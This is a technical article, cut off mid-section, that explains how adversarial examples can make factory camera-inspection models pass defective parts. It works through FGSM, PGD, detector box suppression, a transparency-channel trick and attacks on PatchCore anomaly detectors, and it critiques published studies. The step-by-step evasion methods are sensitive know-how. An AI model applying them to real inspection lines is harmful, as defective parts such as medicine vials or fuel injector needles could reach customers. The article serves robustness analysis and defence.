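# Adversarial examples against industrial visual quality-inspection models, and what they imply for production reliability

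## How a camera inspection station decides whether a part passes

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to check manufactured parts for defects such as scratches, cracks, bent pins or particles in a vial of medicine. Older systems compare grey levels with limits that an engineer sets by hand, while newer ones use neural networks, which learn from example images. Publications on these newer systems rose by nearly 380% from 2019 to 2023, according to *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025).

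An attacker can often compute a change to an image, sometimes too small to notice, that makes a neural network give a particular wrong answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. In a factory, the most dangerous wrong answer is "good" for a defective part, because the part then moves on towards the customer. Whether an altered image gets a defective part passed depends on the whole station, since the network's output goes through thresholds, rules and a mechanical gate before any part moves.

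### One part, from the lamp to the reject gate

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station that Bosch's Indian company runs in series production to check fuel injector needles. The needle sits in a rotating fixture under an LED bar light. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs a machine's motors and valves, coordinates the rotation with the cameras. The needle turns in steps of 20 degrees, and at each of the 18 stops one camera photographs the seat, where the needle seals, while another photographs the shaft, for a total of 36 images per needle. The station takes this many because glare on the polished metal may hide a scratch at one angle but not at the next. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025)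 explains that engineers match the lighting to the material so that defects stand out from the surrounding surface before any software runs.

Software then shrinks each shaft image from the camera's 1280 by 1024 pixels to 224 by 224, about one twenty-sixth as many. Other stations also crop the images. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a pharmaceutical line that fills plastic vials in strips of five. The system there divides every vial into four regions and uses three frames of each strip, so the model receives 60 small greyscale pictures per strip.

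At the needle station, one model outlines possible defects on the seat and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software discards any below 0.50. A second model labels every shaft image as good or bad. Fixed rules then decide whether the needle passes. They compare each remaining seat defect with the manufacturing standard, ignoring marks of up to 8 by 8 pixels and tolerating marks of up to 28 by 28 pixels in most of the lower seat region, unless one image contains more than five tolerable marks. The needle fails if any view shows a seat defect outside these limits, or if at least three of its 18 shaft images are labelled bad.

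The last step is mechanical and depends on timing. *DeltaVisionX* (2026) describes a low-cost sorter in which a sensor under the conveyor emits pulses as the belt moves. The PLC counts the pulses from the moment of detection and fires a pneumatic piston when the object has covered the known distance from the camera, so the piston still hits the object if the belt speed changes. In the lentil sorter of *Low-Cost Machine Vision System for Sorting Green Lentils* (2025), pneumatic ejectors remove the defective grains and the rest travel on. In designs like these, a part passes unless it is ejected.

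The station has to do all of this at production speed. The vial line allows 500 milliseconds between strips, which leaves little time for extra checks on a suspicious image.

### Classifiers, defect detectors and anomaly detectors

A classifier assigns a whole image to a category, usually good or bad, after training on labelled examples of both. Krishnaraj and Chopade trained and tested the needle station's shaft classifier on 7,933 images. Only 454 showed a bad shaft, so they weighted that category more heavily. They started with a backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into numerical features, which others had already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They froze most of its weights and retrained only the last block and the output layer. On 795 images held back for testing, the classifier caught all 46 bad shafts and wrongly flagged three good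 ones.

Defect detectors also learn from labelled defects, but they mark where each defect lies with a box or an outline. In *Automated Defect Detection for Mass-Produced Electronic Components*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used YOLO, a family of fast box-drawing networks, to inspect all six sides of small electronic switches. They had too few pictures of defective switches, a common difficulty, so they generated artificial ones. Their best version reached 95.5% accuracy in 285 milliseconds, about 0.9 seconds faster than a method based on grey-level limits. The seat model at the needle station draws outlines. On single images, it found only 37% of the labelled defects in its test set, and only 53% of its findings were correct. The station still works because the model has many chances to detect a defective needle.

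Both kinds of model depend on someone having collected the relevant defects beforehand. An anomaly detector does without them. It trains only on good parts and scores how far a new image departs from what it learned, so it can in principle flag a defect that nobody has yet encountered. Ferrari and colleagues trained theirs on 2.8 million pictures of sound vials. The network compresses each picture to 64 numbers and rebuilds it from them, and the score is

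score = 1 − SSIM(original, rebuilt picture),

where SSIM, the structural similarity index, equals 1 for identical pictures. Having practised only on good vials, the network rebuilds defects badly. In one published example it turned a burn mark into an air bubble, a harmless feature of the good vials, and the mismatch exposed the burn. Other anomaly detectors compare features instead of pictures; PatchCore, from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), keeps a memory of features from good parts for that purpose.

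Vision-language models, which take an image and a written question, can now detect, outline, name and explain a defect in one system. *GenAU* (Zhou, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one such model on public benchmarks only, and found that specialised models were better at outlining. Stations still use rule-based checks alongside all these networks because an acceptance standard consists of sizes, positions and counts, which a fixed rule can apply exactly and an auditor can trace.

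### Misses, false rejects and the threshold between them

An inspection can wrongly pass a defective part, called an escape, or wrongly reject a good one, called a false reject. The miss rate is the share of defective parts that escape. Papers often give recall instead, which is the share of defective parts caught, so recall and the miss rate add up to 100%.

If the model produces a score, a part fails when its score is above the reject threshold. The table shows invented scores for five good and five defective parts, and whether each part passes at three possible thresholds.

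| Score | True state | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | good | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.12 | good | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.21 | good | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.29 | defective | reject | **escape** | **escape** |
| 0.34 | good | **false reject** | pass | pass |
| 0.47 | good | **false reject** | **false reject** | pass |
| 0.52 | defective | reject | reject | **escape** |
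| 0.63 | defective | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.81 | defective | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.94 | defective | reject | reject | reject |
| | Miss rate | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| | False reject rate | 40% | 20% | 0% |

No threshold removes both errors here, because the scores of good and defective parts overlap. Factories also cannot just choose the lowest threshold, because it would reject too many good parts. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a Bosch production dataset in which 0.6% of examples are anomalous. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 parts contains 60 defective ones, and a false reject rate of 5% would throw out 497 good parts. The same paper lists waste, downtime and a loss of trust in the system as consequences of false alarms. Alzarooni and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can mislead when defects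 are rare. At a defect rate of 0.6%, a station that passed every part would be 99.4% accurate.

When Krishnaraj and Chopade let any finding by either model reject the needle, the needle station caught all 104 defective needles in the test but also rejected 159 of the 276 good ones (57.6%). With the full set of rules, it still caught all 104 and rejected 30 good needles (10.9%). The test is too small to show that the station never misses a defective needle, because a station that misses nearly 3% of them would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 104.

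Researchers usually summarise a scoring model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one. In the table, the defective part scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs of one defective and one good part, so the AUROC is 0.92. Random guessing would give 0.5. AUROC makes models easy to compare because it doesn't require a threshold, but it doesn't measure how many defects a factory would miss once it sets one.

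A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many defects at a given threshold. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.974 for one anomaly detector on images of real production defects. At a threshold that rejected 6.8% of good images, the same detector missed 29.3% of point defects. This may be partly because the AUROC covered every defect type, while the miss rate covered only small defects. But when Deng repeated the test with three different selections of good images for setting up the detector and its threshold, the AUROC changed by only about 0.006, while the miss rate on the same 33 defect images ranged from 12% to 55%. For this reason, *LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark for battery electrodes, also reports the false reject rate at the threshold that catches 95% of defects.

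Deng set thresholds using only good parts. He sorted the scores of 150 good images and took the 142nd lowest as the threshold, which gives at least 95% confidence that no more than 10% of future good parts will fail. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence would require at least 299 good images. This kind of guarantee limits false rejects but not missed defects, and it holds only while future good parts and their images resemble the calibration set. Ferrari and colleagues instead tuned a separate threshold for each vial region, using both good and defective samples. They reject the whole strip if any of its 60 pictures fails. This policy lowers the risk of letting a defect through but produces more false rejects, so they had to retune the thresholds to allow for it.

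Manufacturers then hold the threshold fixed. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) describes settings that a company can lock and keep under version control, as required for a validated medical process. A fixed threshold also gives an attacker a fixed score to get below. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and an attacker lowers one defective part's score in the table from 0.63 to 0.35. The miss rate rises from 20% to 40%, but the AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.88.

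The common summary of a defect detector's performance is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled defect of the same type closely enough, often meaning that the area they share is at least half the area they cover together. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled defects that the model finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one defect type, and mAP is the mean over all types. mAP scores individual boxes rather than the decision to pass or reject a part. Krishnaraj and Chopade chose their seat model by its results at a fixed confidence limit of 0.50 instead of by mAP, arguing that production requires a fixed limit.

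### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model decides wrongly. In the notation of most attack papers, *x* is the image of a defective part, *s(x)* its score and *τ* the reject threshold. The station rejects the part because *s(x)* > *τ*. The attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

*s(x + δ)* ≤ *τ*, with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

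*ε* is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. On a scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel become up to 8 grey levels lighter or darker, about 3% of the brightness range. A pixel at 120 could therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget is a proxy for "hard to notice". It suits small changes spread over an entire image, but not an adversarial patch, which is a visible pattern that covers only a small area and whose pixels can change by any amount.

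A corruption is an unintended change, such as blur, sensor noise, a dimming lamp or a part that sits slightly askew. It can also cause escapes, and it may alter the pixels far more than an attack does, but nobody has chosen its direction. A very simple model might add up all the pixel values of a 224 by 224 greyscale picture, using weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by *ε* mostly cancels out in the sum. An attacker who chooses whether each pixel moves up or down by *ε* can make all 50,176 effects add up, which shifts the score about 224 times as far as the noise typically does. Real networks are more complicated, but this example shows why good results on noisy images are weak evidence of resistance to attack.

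Tampering with training data changes what the model learns, whereas an adversarial example changes only the model's input. For instance, an attacker could add pictures of scratched parts to the "good" set used to train an anomaly detector, and the finished model would then accept scratched parts without any change to their images.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, he has the full model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, he can't see the model's internals. He may be able to submit images and observe the verdicts, or he may compute the attack on a surrogate model that he does have and rely on transfer, which means the attack also works on a model it wasn't computed on. Models built on public backbones fall between these cases, because part of what they are built from is public even though the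 finished model is proprietary. For example, anyone can download ImageNet weights like those that Krishnaraj and Chopade left largely frozen in their shaft classifier.

The effect of an adversarial change also depends on where it enters the station. An attacker who alters the image file after capture can control every pixel exactly, but a change to the part, the light or the lens must still work after the optics, the part's rotation and the shrinking of the image have affected how it appears. An attack that succeeds on image files may therefore not work on a part in front of the camera.

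An attacker usually wants a defective part to pass as good, and how much they must change depends on how the station decides. For the vial strip, they must lower the score of every picture that shows the defect below that picture's threshold. For the needle, they must alter every view in which the seat model would find the defect, but shrinking the finding below the tolerated size is enough. An attacker may instead want to stop the line by causing false rejects, which requires raising the score of only one of the 60 pictures of each good vial strip.

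## How small pixel changes hide a defect from a classifier or detector

Training a neural network and attacking one rely on the same calculation. A loss function, *J*, measures how far the network's output is from a given label, and software can compute how *J* responds to a small change in any weight or pixel value. Training uses this calculation to adjust the weights so that *J* falls, while a white-box attacker uses it to adjust the pixels so that *J* rises.

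### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Self-healing neural networks via modular patch layers* credits to Goodfellow and colleagues. It changes every pixel once, by the whole perturbation budget:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*x*, *y*)).

In this formula, *x* is the image of a defective part and *y* is its correct label, "defective". The gradient ∇ₓ *J* contains one number per pixel, which is positive if lightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The attacker computes the gradient, keeps only the signs, lightens the pixels with a plus by *ε*, darkens those with a minus by *ε*, and clips the results to the valid brightness range. With *ε* = 2/255, a pixel at grey level 120 becomes 122 or 118.

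A linear model, which adds up weighted pixel values like the simple one described earlier, shows how far such small steps can move a score. Take a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and weights of either +0.01 or −0.01. The gradient of this score is just the list of weights, so an attacker who wants a lower score darkens the pixels with positive weights and lightens the others. As *Ten years after ImageNet* derives, the largest possible shift is the budget times the average size of the weights times the number of pixels:

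2/255 × 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 0.78.

With random signs, the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

2/255 × 0.01 × √10,000 ≈ 0.008.

Suppose the reject threshold is 0.40 and a defective part scores 0.63. Random noise of this size will almost never move the score below 0.61. The attacker needs to lower it by 0.23, which he can do by changing 5,865 pixels by one grey level each. In practice he may need a few more, because he can't darken a pixel that is already black.

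FGSM as written pushes the image away from the label "defective" without choosing where it ends up. *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (2019), which attacks a model that checks chip layouts, separates these untargeted attacks from targeted ones, in which the attacker picks the wrong answer he wants. For an escape, the targeted version is

*x′* = *x* − *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*x*, "good")).

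If a classifier has only the labels "good" and "defective", both formulas usually give the same image. If it has several defect labels, an untargeted attack may only change the label from "scratch" to "dent", and the part still fails inspection.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient of a real network changes as the image changes, so the signs computed at the start may be wrong by the end of a large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

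*xₜ₊₁* = Π(*xₜ* + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*xₜ*, *y*))).

The step size *α* is smaller than the budget, and Π stands for projection, which, as *ADS Guard* explains, keeps the total change within the budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, as in *Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles*.
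2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the current image.
3. Move every pixel by *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than *ε* from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Cut off any value outside the valid brightness range.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the score falls below the reject threshold.

With a budget of 8 grey levels and steps of 2, a pixel at 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128. It then stays at 128 unless its gradient changes sign, in which case later steps can lower it again. FGSM can't make that correction because it takes only one step.

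*Evasion Attacks* (2026) compares FGSM and PGD on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images. At a budget of 0.02, about 5 grey levels, the classifier got 97.58% of images right under PGD with 20 steps, nearly the same as under FGSM. At 0.15, about 38 grey levels, PGD cut its accuracy to 32.47%, while FGSM did much less damage in this range. One would expect this if the network behaves almost linearly close to the original image but not further away. A good result against FGSM alone can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

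The stronger attack takes more time. Twenty steps require 20 gradient calculations per image, and an attacker who alters live images has to finish them before the station accepts or rejects the part. A universal perturbation would avoid this delay because the attacker can compute it in advance.

### Suppressing a detector's boxes

A defect detector has no single label for the attacker to push against. It proposes many candidate boxes, each with a confidence, and the station discards those below a limit. The software also merges overlapping boxes by keeping the most confident one. To hide a defect, an attacker has to push every candidate under the limit. One loss that does this is

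*L*(*x*) = Σₖ max(0, *cₖ*(*x*) − *t*),

where *cₖ* is the confidence of candidate *k* and *t* is the station's limit. The attacker now lowers the loss instead of raising it, so the plus sign in the PGD formula becomes a minus. The loss reaches zero when no box is left above the limit.

Suppose three overlapping boxes cover one scratch with confidences of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.56, and the limit is 0.50. The loss is the sum of each box's excess over the limit, 0.32 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.62. If the attacker lowers only the strongest box, to 0.45, the loss is still 0.30. The detector then reports the 0.74 box instead, and the part still fails inspection.

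Raising the detector's ordinary training loss is a less direct way to get a defective part past inspection. That loss combines errors in box position, defect type and confidence, so an attack can raise it by shifting a box, labelling a scratch as a crack or adding boxes where there is no defect. A station that rejects any part with a box would still reject the part in all three cases.

Much of the research on hiding objects from detectors concerns people rather than defects. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes printed patterns that stop a detector from finding the person who wears them. It distinguishes these from attacks that make small changes to image pixels, which it describes as impossible to carry out in the physical world. FGSM and PGD, in the form given above, are pixel attacks because they require access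 to the image after the camera has taken it.

### Tests on soothers, shaver parts and printed logos

The clearest figures from a real manufacturer's images come from STAR, an EU research project on AI in manufacturing. In *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise defects in the "cherry", or upper part, of a Philips baby soother. They then attacked the classifiers with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and NewtonFool, using the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the classification changes, while NewtonFool gradually lowers the model's confidence in its original classification.

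Before the attacks, the classifiers were 93% to 98% accurate. FGSM, DeepFool and PGD each reduced accuracy to below 30%, while under NewtonFool it was still 84%. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, was the only defence tested that worked across the attacks. The paper plots the accuracy it restored but doesn't state it in the text. Three simpler defences, including JPEG compression, restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool but failed against FGSM and PGD. They probably worked against DeepFool because it moves an image only just across the decision boundary, so slight smoothing can move it back.

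Iber-Oleff, a Portuguese maker of plastic car parts, also supplied inspection tasks to the project. A model must check that the clips and slats in its air vents are present and correctly seated. Rožanec and colleagues name the company as a partner in the work on attacks but don't report accuracy separately for its parts.

An accuracy below 30% doesn't show that most defective soothers would pass inspection. Suppose a test set contains 90 good parts and 10 defective ones, and 70 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. All 10 defective parts may have passed, or none of them. An attacker who only wanted defective parts to pass would leave the good parts alone, and hiding all 10 defects would lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points while raising the miss rate to 100%.

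*Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) gives the more detailed account of the Philips work. The study used 592 images of a decorative shaver part, of which 203 were normal, 198 had flow lines and 191 had marks. A second set of 3,564 images showed the Philips logo printed on a product, including 244 double prints and 620 interrupted prints. On the shop floor, the printer triggers a camera inside a light box as soon as it applies the logo. A classifier on an industrial server then decides whether the product continues to assembly.

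They ran ten attacks on small networks of the same general type as the one in the factory. On the logos, PGD and a closely related attack did the most damage. NewtonFool and the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the network, had little effect, but they were limited to five iterations and may have stopped too early to succeed. For the shaver part, adversarial training restored the accuracy lost to the gradient-based attacks. As with the soothers, the paper presents the accuracies in charts and doesn't report misses. Its two-class results are easy to misread because the classes are attacked and unattacked images, not defective and good parts.

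The attacks were also untargeted, so one might make the model label a double print as an interrupted print. That would lower accuracy, but the product would still be rejected.

The budgets in this study were large. Anastasiou and colleagues scaled brightness from 0 to 1 and list a budget of 0.3 for PGD, about 77 grey levels, which visibly spoiled the logo images. For FGSM they list 1.0, the entire brightness range. A change of that size would turn nearly every pixel black or white and erase the product, which is hard to reconcile with the published pictures and with their description of FGSM's effect on the images as slight.

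Anastasiou and colleagues attacked the images only after preprocessing. For the logos, this included Otsu's method, which picks a brightness threshold and turns every pixel either black or white. This would erase most of a small change to the camera's file, because only pixels close to the threshold could flip. To use the attack as tested, an attacker would need to change the images on the server, between the preprocessing and the network. Anastasiou and colleagues assume that the attacker can access the server, but this is a stronger assumption than that the attacker can tamper with the camera.

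### Steel defects under growing budgets

*Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, PLOS One, February 2026) tested a defect detector on four kinds of surface damage on steel, including crazing (a web of fine cracks), inclusions (foreign material in the surface) and rolled-in scale (oxide that the rollers have pressed into the metal). The table gives the average precision for each defect at an overlap requirement of 50% (mAP@50).

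| Budget *ε* | Grey levels (rounded) | Crazing | Inclusion | Rolled-in scale | Scratches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 26 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 0.15 | 38 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Crazing lost the most, 27% of its original value, and scratches lost the least, 11%. Part of this difference may have little to do with attacks. *TEEP-RCNN* (2026) finds that crazing and rolled-in scale are harder to detect than scratches even on clean images, and attributes this to the way they spread over the surface instead of forming one compact shape.

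A budget of 0.20 is 51 grey levels, a fifth of the brightness range. Jiang and colleagues call the pixel changes perceptible, and changes of that size could also hide a web of hairline cracks from a human inspector, so the last row is poor evidence that an attack can go unnoticed. The first row under attack is more relevant, because at 13 grey levels the score for crazing had already fallen by 0.09, out of a total drop of 0.22.

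The paper doesn't name the algorithm that produced these figures. The table's caption refers to different attack methods, but its rows differ only in the budget. The table also has no row for random noise of the same strength, so one can't tell how much of the decline came from choosing the direction of the changes. The decline is small for a white-box attack. On the handwritten digits, PGD at 0.15 left a classifier right only a third of the time, while here the detector kept more than three quarters of its score for every defect. The tasks and measures are too different for a firm conclusion, but the numbers would also fit a weak attack or ordinary noise.

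A fall in mAP doesn't show how many defects will escape either. It can overstate the danger, as it did for scratches. Their score on the stricter measure mAP@50–95, which averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, fell by 26%, more than twice as much as mAP@50. The detector was still finding many of these scratches but drawing their boxes less exactly, and a badly drawn box can still get a part rejected. mAP can also understate the danger, because it depends on how the detections rank by confidence, not on the confidence values. If an attack halves every confidence, from 0.80 to 0.40 for instance, mAP stays the same, but all of those defects would escape at a station with a fixed limit of 0.50.

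### A second image in the transparency channel

The main claim of Jiang and colleagues concerns a different trick, which exploits transparency. Some image formats store red, green and blue values for each pixel, plus an alpha value that sets how transparent it is. A picture viewer blends a transparent pixel with the background, but many vision models discard alpha and read only the colours. A person can therefore see a different picture from the one the model receives, even though both come from the same file.

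For a greyscale picture on a white background, the attacker sets

*A* = (1 − *I*ₑ) / (1 − *I*ₘ),

where *I*ₑ is the brightness that the person should see and *I*ₘ the brightness that the model should read. If the model should read 0.2 and the person should see 0.6, alpha is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The viewer then mixes half of 0.2 with half of the white background and shows 0.6. The method only works where the hidden picture is at least as dark as the visible one, since alpha can't exceed 1.

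Jiang and colleagues used this method to hide an image of a cat behind one of a screw thread. They also gave such files to three vision-language models, and ChatGPT-4o described one screw as a close-up of "a light-colored puppy". The models read the colours they received correctly. Jiang and colleagues describe the attack as leaving the colour channels unchanged, but their construction replaces them entirely. It has to, because a model that discards alpha can't react to a change in alpha alone.

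The transparency-channel attack is therefore a way to deceive the person who checks the file, rather than a small change that hides a defect from the model. An attacker who can replace the colours could substitute a picture of a good part, and the model would pass it with or without the transparency channel. The channel helps only if somebody later opens the same file and expects to see the real part.

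A factory camera probably wouldn't supply a transparency channel, because image sensors measure light and transparency is added by editing software. Inspection cameras normally deliver greyscale or colour values. The classifiers of Anastasiou and colleagues accept one brightness value per pixel, and the vial line described earlier also uses greyscale pictures, so neither has a place for a transparency value. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the trick with a camera. They propose a check that compares the two views of each file. In a test on 2,000 images, it missed 4.6% of the manipulated ones and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the normal ones. A station could also reject any file with a fourth channel, which would be simpler.

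Files collected for training are a more plausible route, since they may come from many sources and people do look through them. In the detector experiment, which followed this route, Jiang and colleagues trained a YOLO detector on a set in which 80% of the images were manipulated, which is a lot for an attacker to slip in. The detector's accuracy fell, but this is tampering with training data, not an adversarial example against a finished model.

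The size of the damage is also unclear. A comparison table in the paper lists mAP drops of 14.6% for the transparency trick, 15.2% for FGSM and 25.3% for Boundary Attack, a black-box method that needs only the model's final decisions. But the text treats 25.3% as the level to which mAP fell. If the table is right, the trick reduced mAP slightly less than FGSM did, which doesn't fit the "systemic collapse" described in the paper.

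*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) found that altering training images had little effect on steel inspection, even when an attacker altered more than half of the images in a class. Wrong labels did serious damage with less than 12% of the training data compromised, mainly to the model's estimates of how large and how critical a defect was. The two studies may be more consistent than they seem, because if a file shows the annotator a damaged screw and the model a cat, the annotator's label is wrong for the picture the model learns from.

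### Which studies count missed defects

Few attack studies on inspection models report missed defects. *An Integrated and Robust Vision System*, on screw-thread inspection, comes closest, reporting recall and the recognition rate for each defect type alongside mAP. It attacks a YOLO-type detector with fixed weights, so its results concern altered inputs, not altered training data. The three attacks add a faint layer in the transparency channel, shift the colour balance, and place high-contrast patches on critical areas such as thread edges. A colour shift over the whole image is closer to a lighting fault than to FGSM, and an engineer could probably spot it by checking each image's average colour.

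Work on circuit boards is less directly relevant. In *SHIELD-PCB*, Ghosh, Roy and colleagues (2024) used FGSM to attack a small network that sorts components into 20 types, such as resistors and capacitors. An error there could let a wrongly placed component through, but the network doesn't look for cracks or bad solder joints. They say accuracy was high after adversarial training and filtering, but they don't give the perturbation budget or the accuracy before and after the attack, so their results don't show how vulnerable the model was.

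Even recall can mislead, because a detector's recall is usually the share of labelled defects it finds in single images, not the share of defective parts it catches. Bosch's needle station compensates for a weak seat model by photographing each needle from many angles. An attack that halves a detector's recall on single images could leave such a station's miss rate almost unchanged if it doesn't hide the same defect in every view.

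## How anomaly detectors trained on good parts are attacked

An attacker uses PGD to lower the anomaly score itself, because a detector trained only on good parts has no "defective" label to attack.

How much of the image an attacker has to change depends on how the detector computes its score. PatchCore, the detector with a memory of good parts, is a good example because many later detectors use the same design. It also works on real products, with an average AUROC of 0.981 on three sets of inspection images of ampoules and vials (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026, *Mahalanobis PatchCore*).

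### How PatchCore scores a part

PatchCore needs images of good parts and a backbone that others have already trained, usually on ImageNet. The backbone's weights never change. Before production, the software builds a memory bank:

1. The backbone converts each image of a good part into a grid of overlapping patches, with a list of features for every patch. Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma use 1,024 numbers per patch.
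2. The software pools the patch features from all the good images.
3. It keeps a representative selection of them, because many patches of good parts look nearly the same.

During production, it scores each new part against that bank:

4. The same backbone converts the new image into patch features.
5. For each patch, the software finds the most similar entry in the bank. The distance to that entry is the patch's score.
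6. The highest patch score becomes the image score, and the part fails if it exceeds the reject threshold.

In symbols, the score of a patch with features *u* is

*a*(*u*) = min ‖*u* − *m*‖², taken over all entries *m* in the memory bank,

and the image score *s*(*x*) is the largest *a*(*u*) in the image. The minimum helps the attacker, because a scratched patch only has to resemble some patch of some good part, not the patch that belongs in its place. The maximum hinders him, because he has to deal with every suspicious patch.

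Suppose the reject threshold is 2.5, three patches of a scratched part score 4.1, 3.6 and 1.2, and all the others score lower. The image score is the highest patch score, 4.1, so the part fails. If the attacker lowers only the first patch, to 2.3, the image score becomes 3.6 and the part still fails. The part passes only if the attacker also lowers the second patch below the threshold, for example to 2.4.

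Following the gradient of the image score is an inefficient way to make the part pass, because that gradient depends only on the patch that currently scores highest. Neighbouring patches share pixels, so a step that lowers the first patch's score may raise the second's. The attacker can instead lower the total excess over the threshold, as with the overlapping boxes of a defect detector. Here the excess is 1.6 + 1.1 = 2.7, and the part passes when the excess reaches zero. For a false reject, the attacker needs to raise only one patch's score above 2.5.

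Some versions of PatchCore multiply the highest patch score by a weight that depends on the bank entries around the nearest one. With nine entries, the weight in Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma's formula is between 8/9 and 1, so it lowers the score by at most 11% and never raises it. An attack that brings every patch score below 2.5 therefore also works on these versions at the same threshold.

### A smooth substitute for the nearest-neighbour search

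PGD uses the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, and this gradient can change abruptly when a patch's nearest entry in the bank changes. Suppose each feature is a single number and the bank contains 2 and 8. The attacker should lower the value of a patch at 4.9, which is closer to 2, but raise the value of one at 5.1, which is closer to 8. A tiny change to the image can therefore reverse the direction, and in a real image this may happen to hundreds of patches that share the same pixels. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, consider the resulting gradient too noisy for standard attacks.

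PatchCore's search can't block gradient attacks completely, because two other papers report attacking it with 1,000 steps of PGD and almost completely reversing its ranking of good and defective parts. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD, the standard benchmark for industrial anomaly detection, fell from 0.991 to 0.039. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall to 0.072 with changes of only 2 grey levels. Both papers describe their attack as following the gradient of the anomaly score itself. A substitute for the search may therefore reduce the number of steps an attacker needs rather than being essential to the attack.

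Khan and Krawczyk's substitute is the DistanceProbe, a small three-layer network that predicts a patch's distance to the nearest bank entry from the patch's features. To train it, they took 50 images of good parts that the detector didn't use, computed the true distance for each patch, and fitted the probe to log(1 + distance). The probe doesn't search the bank, so its output changes smoothly with the image. On patches held back from training, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was above 0.85 in every product category.

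The attack then takes four steps:

1. Pass the image through the detector's own backbone to get the patch features.
2. Let the probe predict a score for each patch.
3. Compute the gradient of those predictions back to the pixels and take one step of PGD.
4. After 20 steps, give the altered image to the real detector, with its real nearest-neighbour search.

The probe is trained only on patches of good parts, but an attacker hiding a defect starts from defective patches, which usually lie further from the bank. Khan and Krawczyk expect the probe to be accurate only close to good patches. It must still have given a useful direction further away, or the attack wouldn't have worked as well as it did.

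The attacker needs the backbone, the memory bank, extra images of good parts and an outline of the defect in each image of a defective part. They can prepare the first three in advance. On a running line, they would have to find the outline for each defective part before they could start hiding the defect.

### Attacked scores of good and defective parts

The attacks in all three papers alter the image files of both defective and good parts, lowering the scores of the defective ones and raising the scores of the good ones. The AUROC is then computed over all the altered images, although only the attacks on defective parts measure escapes, which are defective parts that pass inspection.

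With the same threshold of 2.5, an attack might raise a good part's score from 1.2 to 3.8 and lower a defective part's score from 4.1 to 3.4. The good part now scores higher, so the AUROC for this pair drops from 1 to 0. But both scores are above the threshold, so the good part is falsely rejected and the defective part is still caught. An AUROC close to zero therefore shows that the attacker can reverse the ranking, but anywhere from a small share to nearly all of the defective parts could pass.

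Khan and Krawczyk's attack has a further complication, because it works on regions within each image. It maximises

*L* = (average predicted score of the good patches) − (average predicted score of the defective patches).

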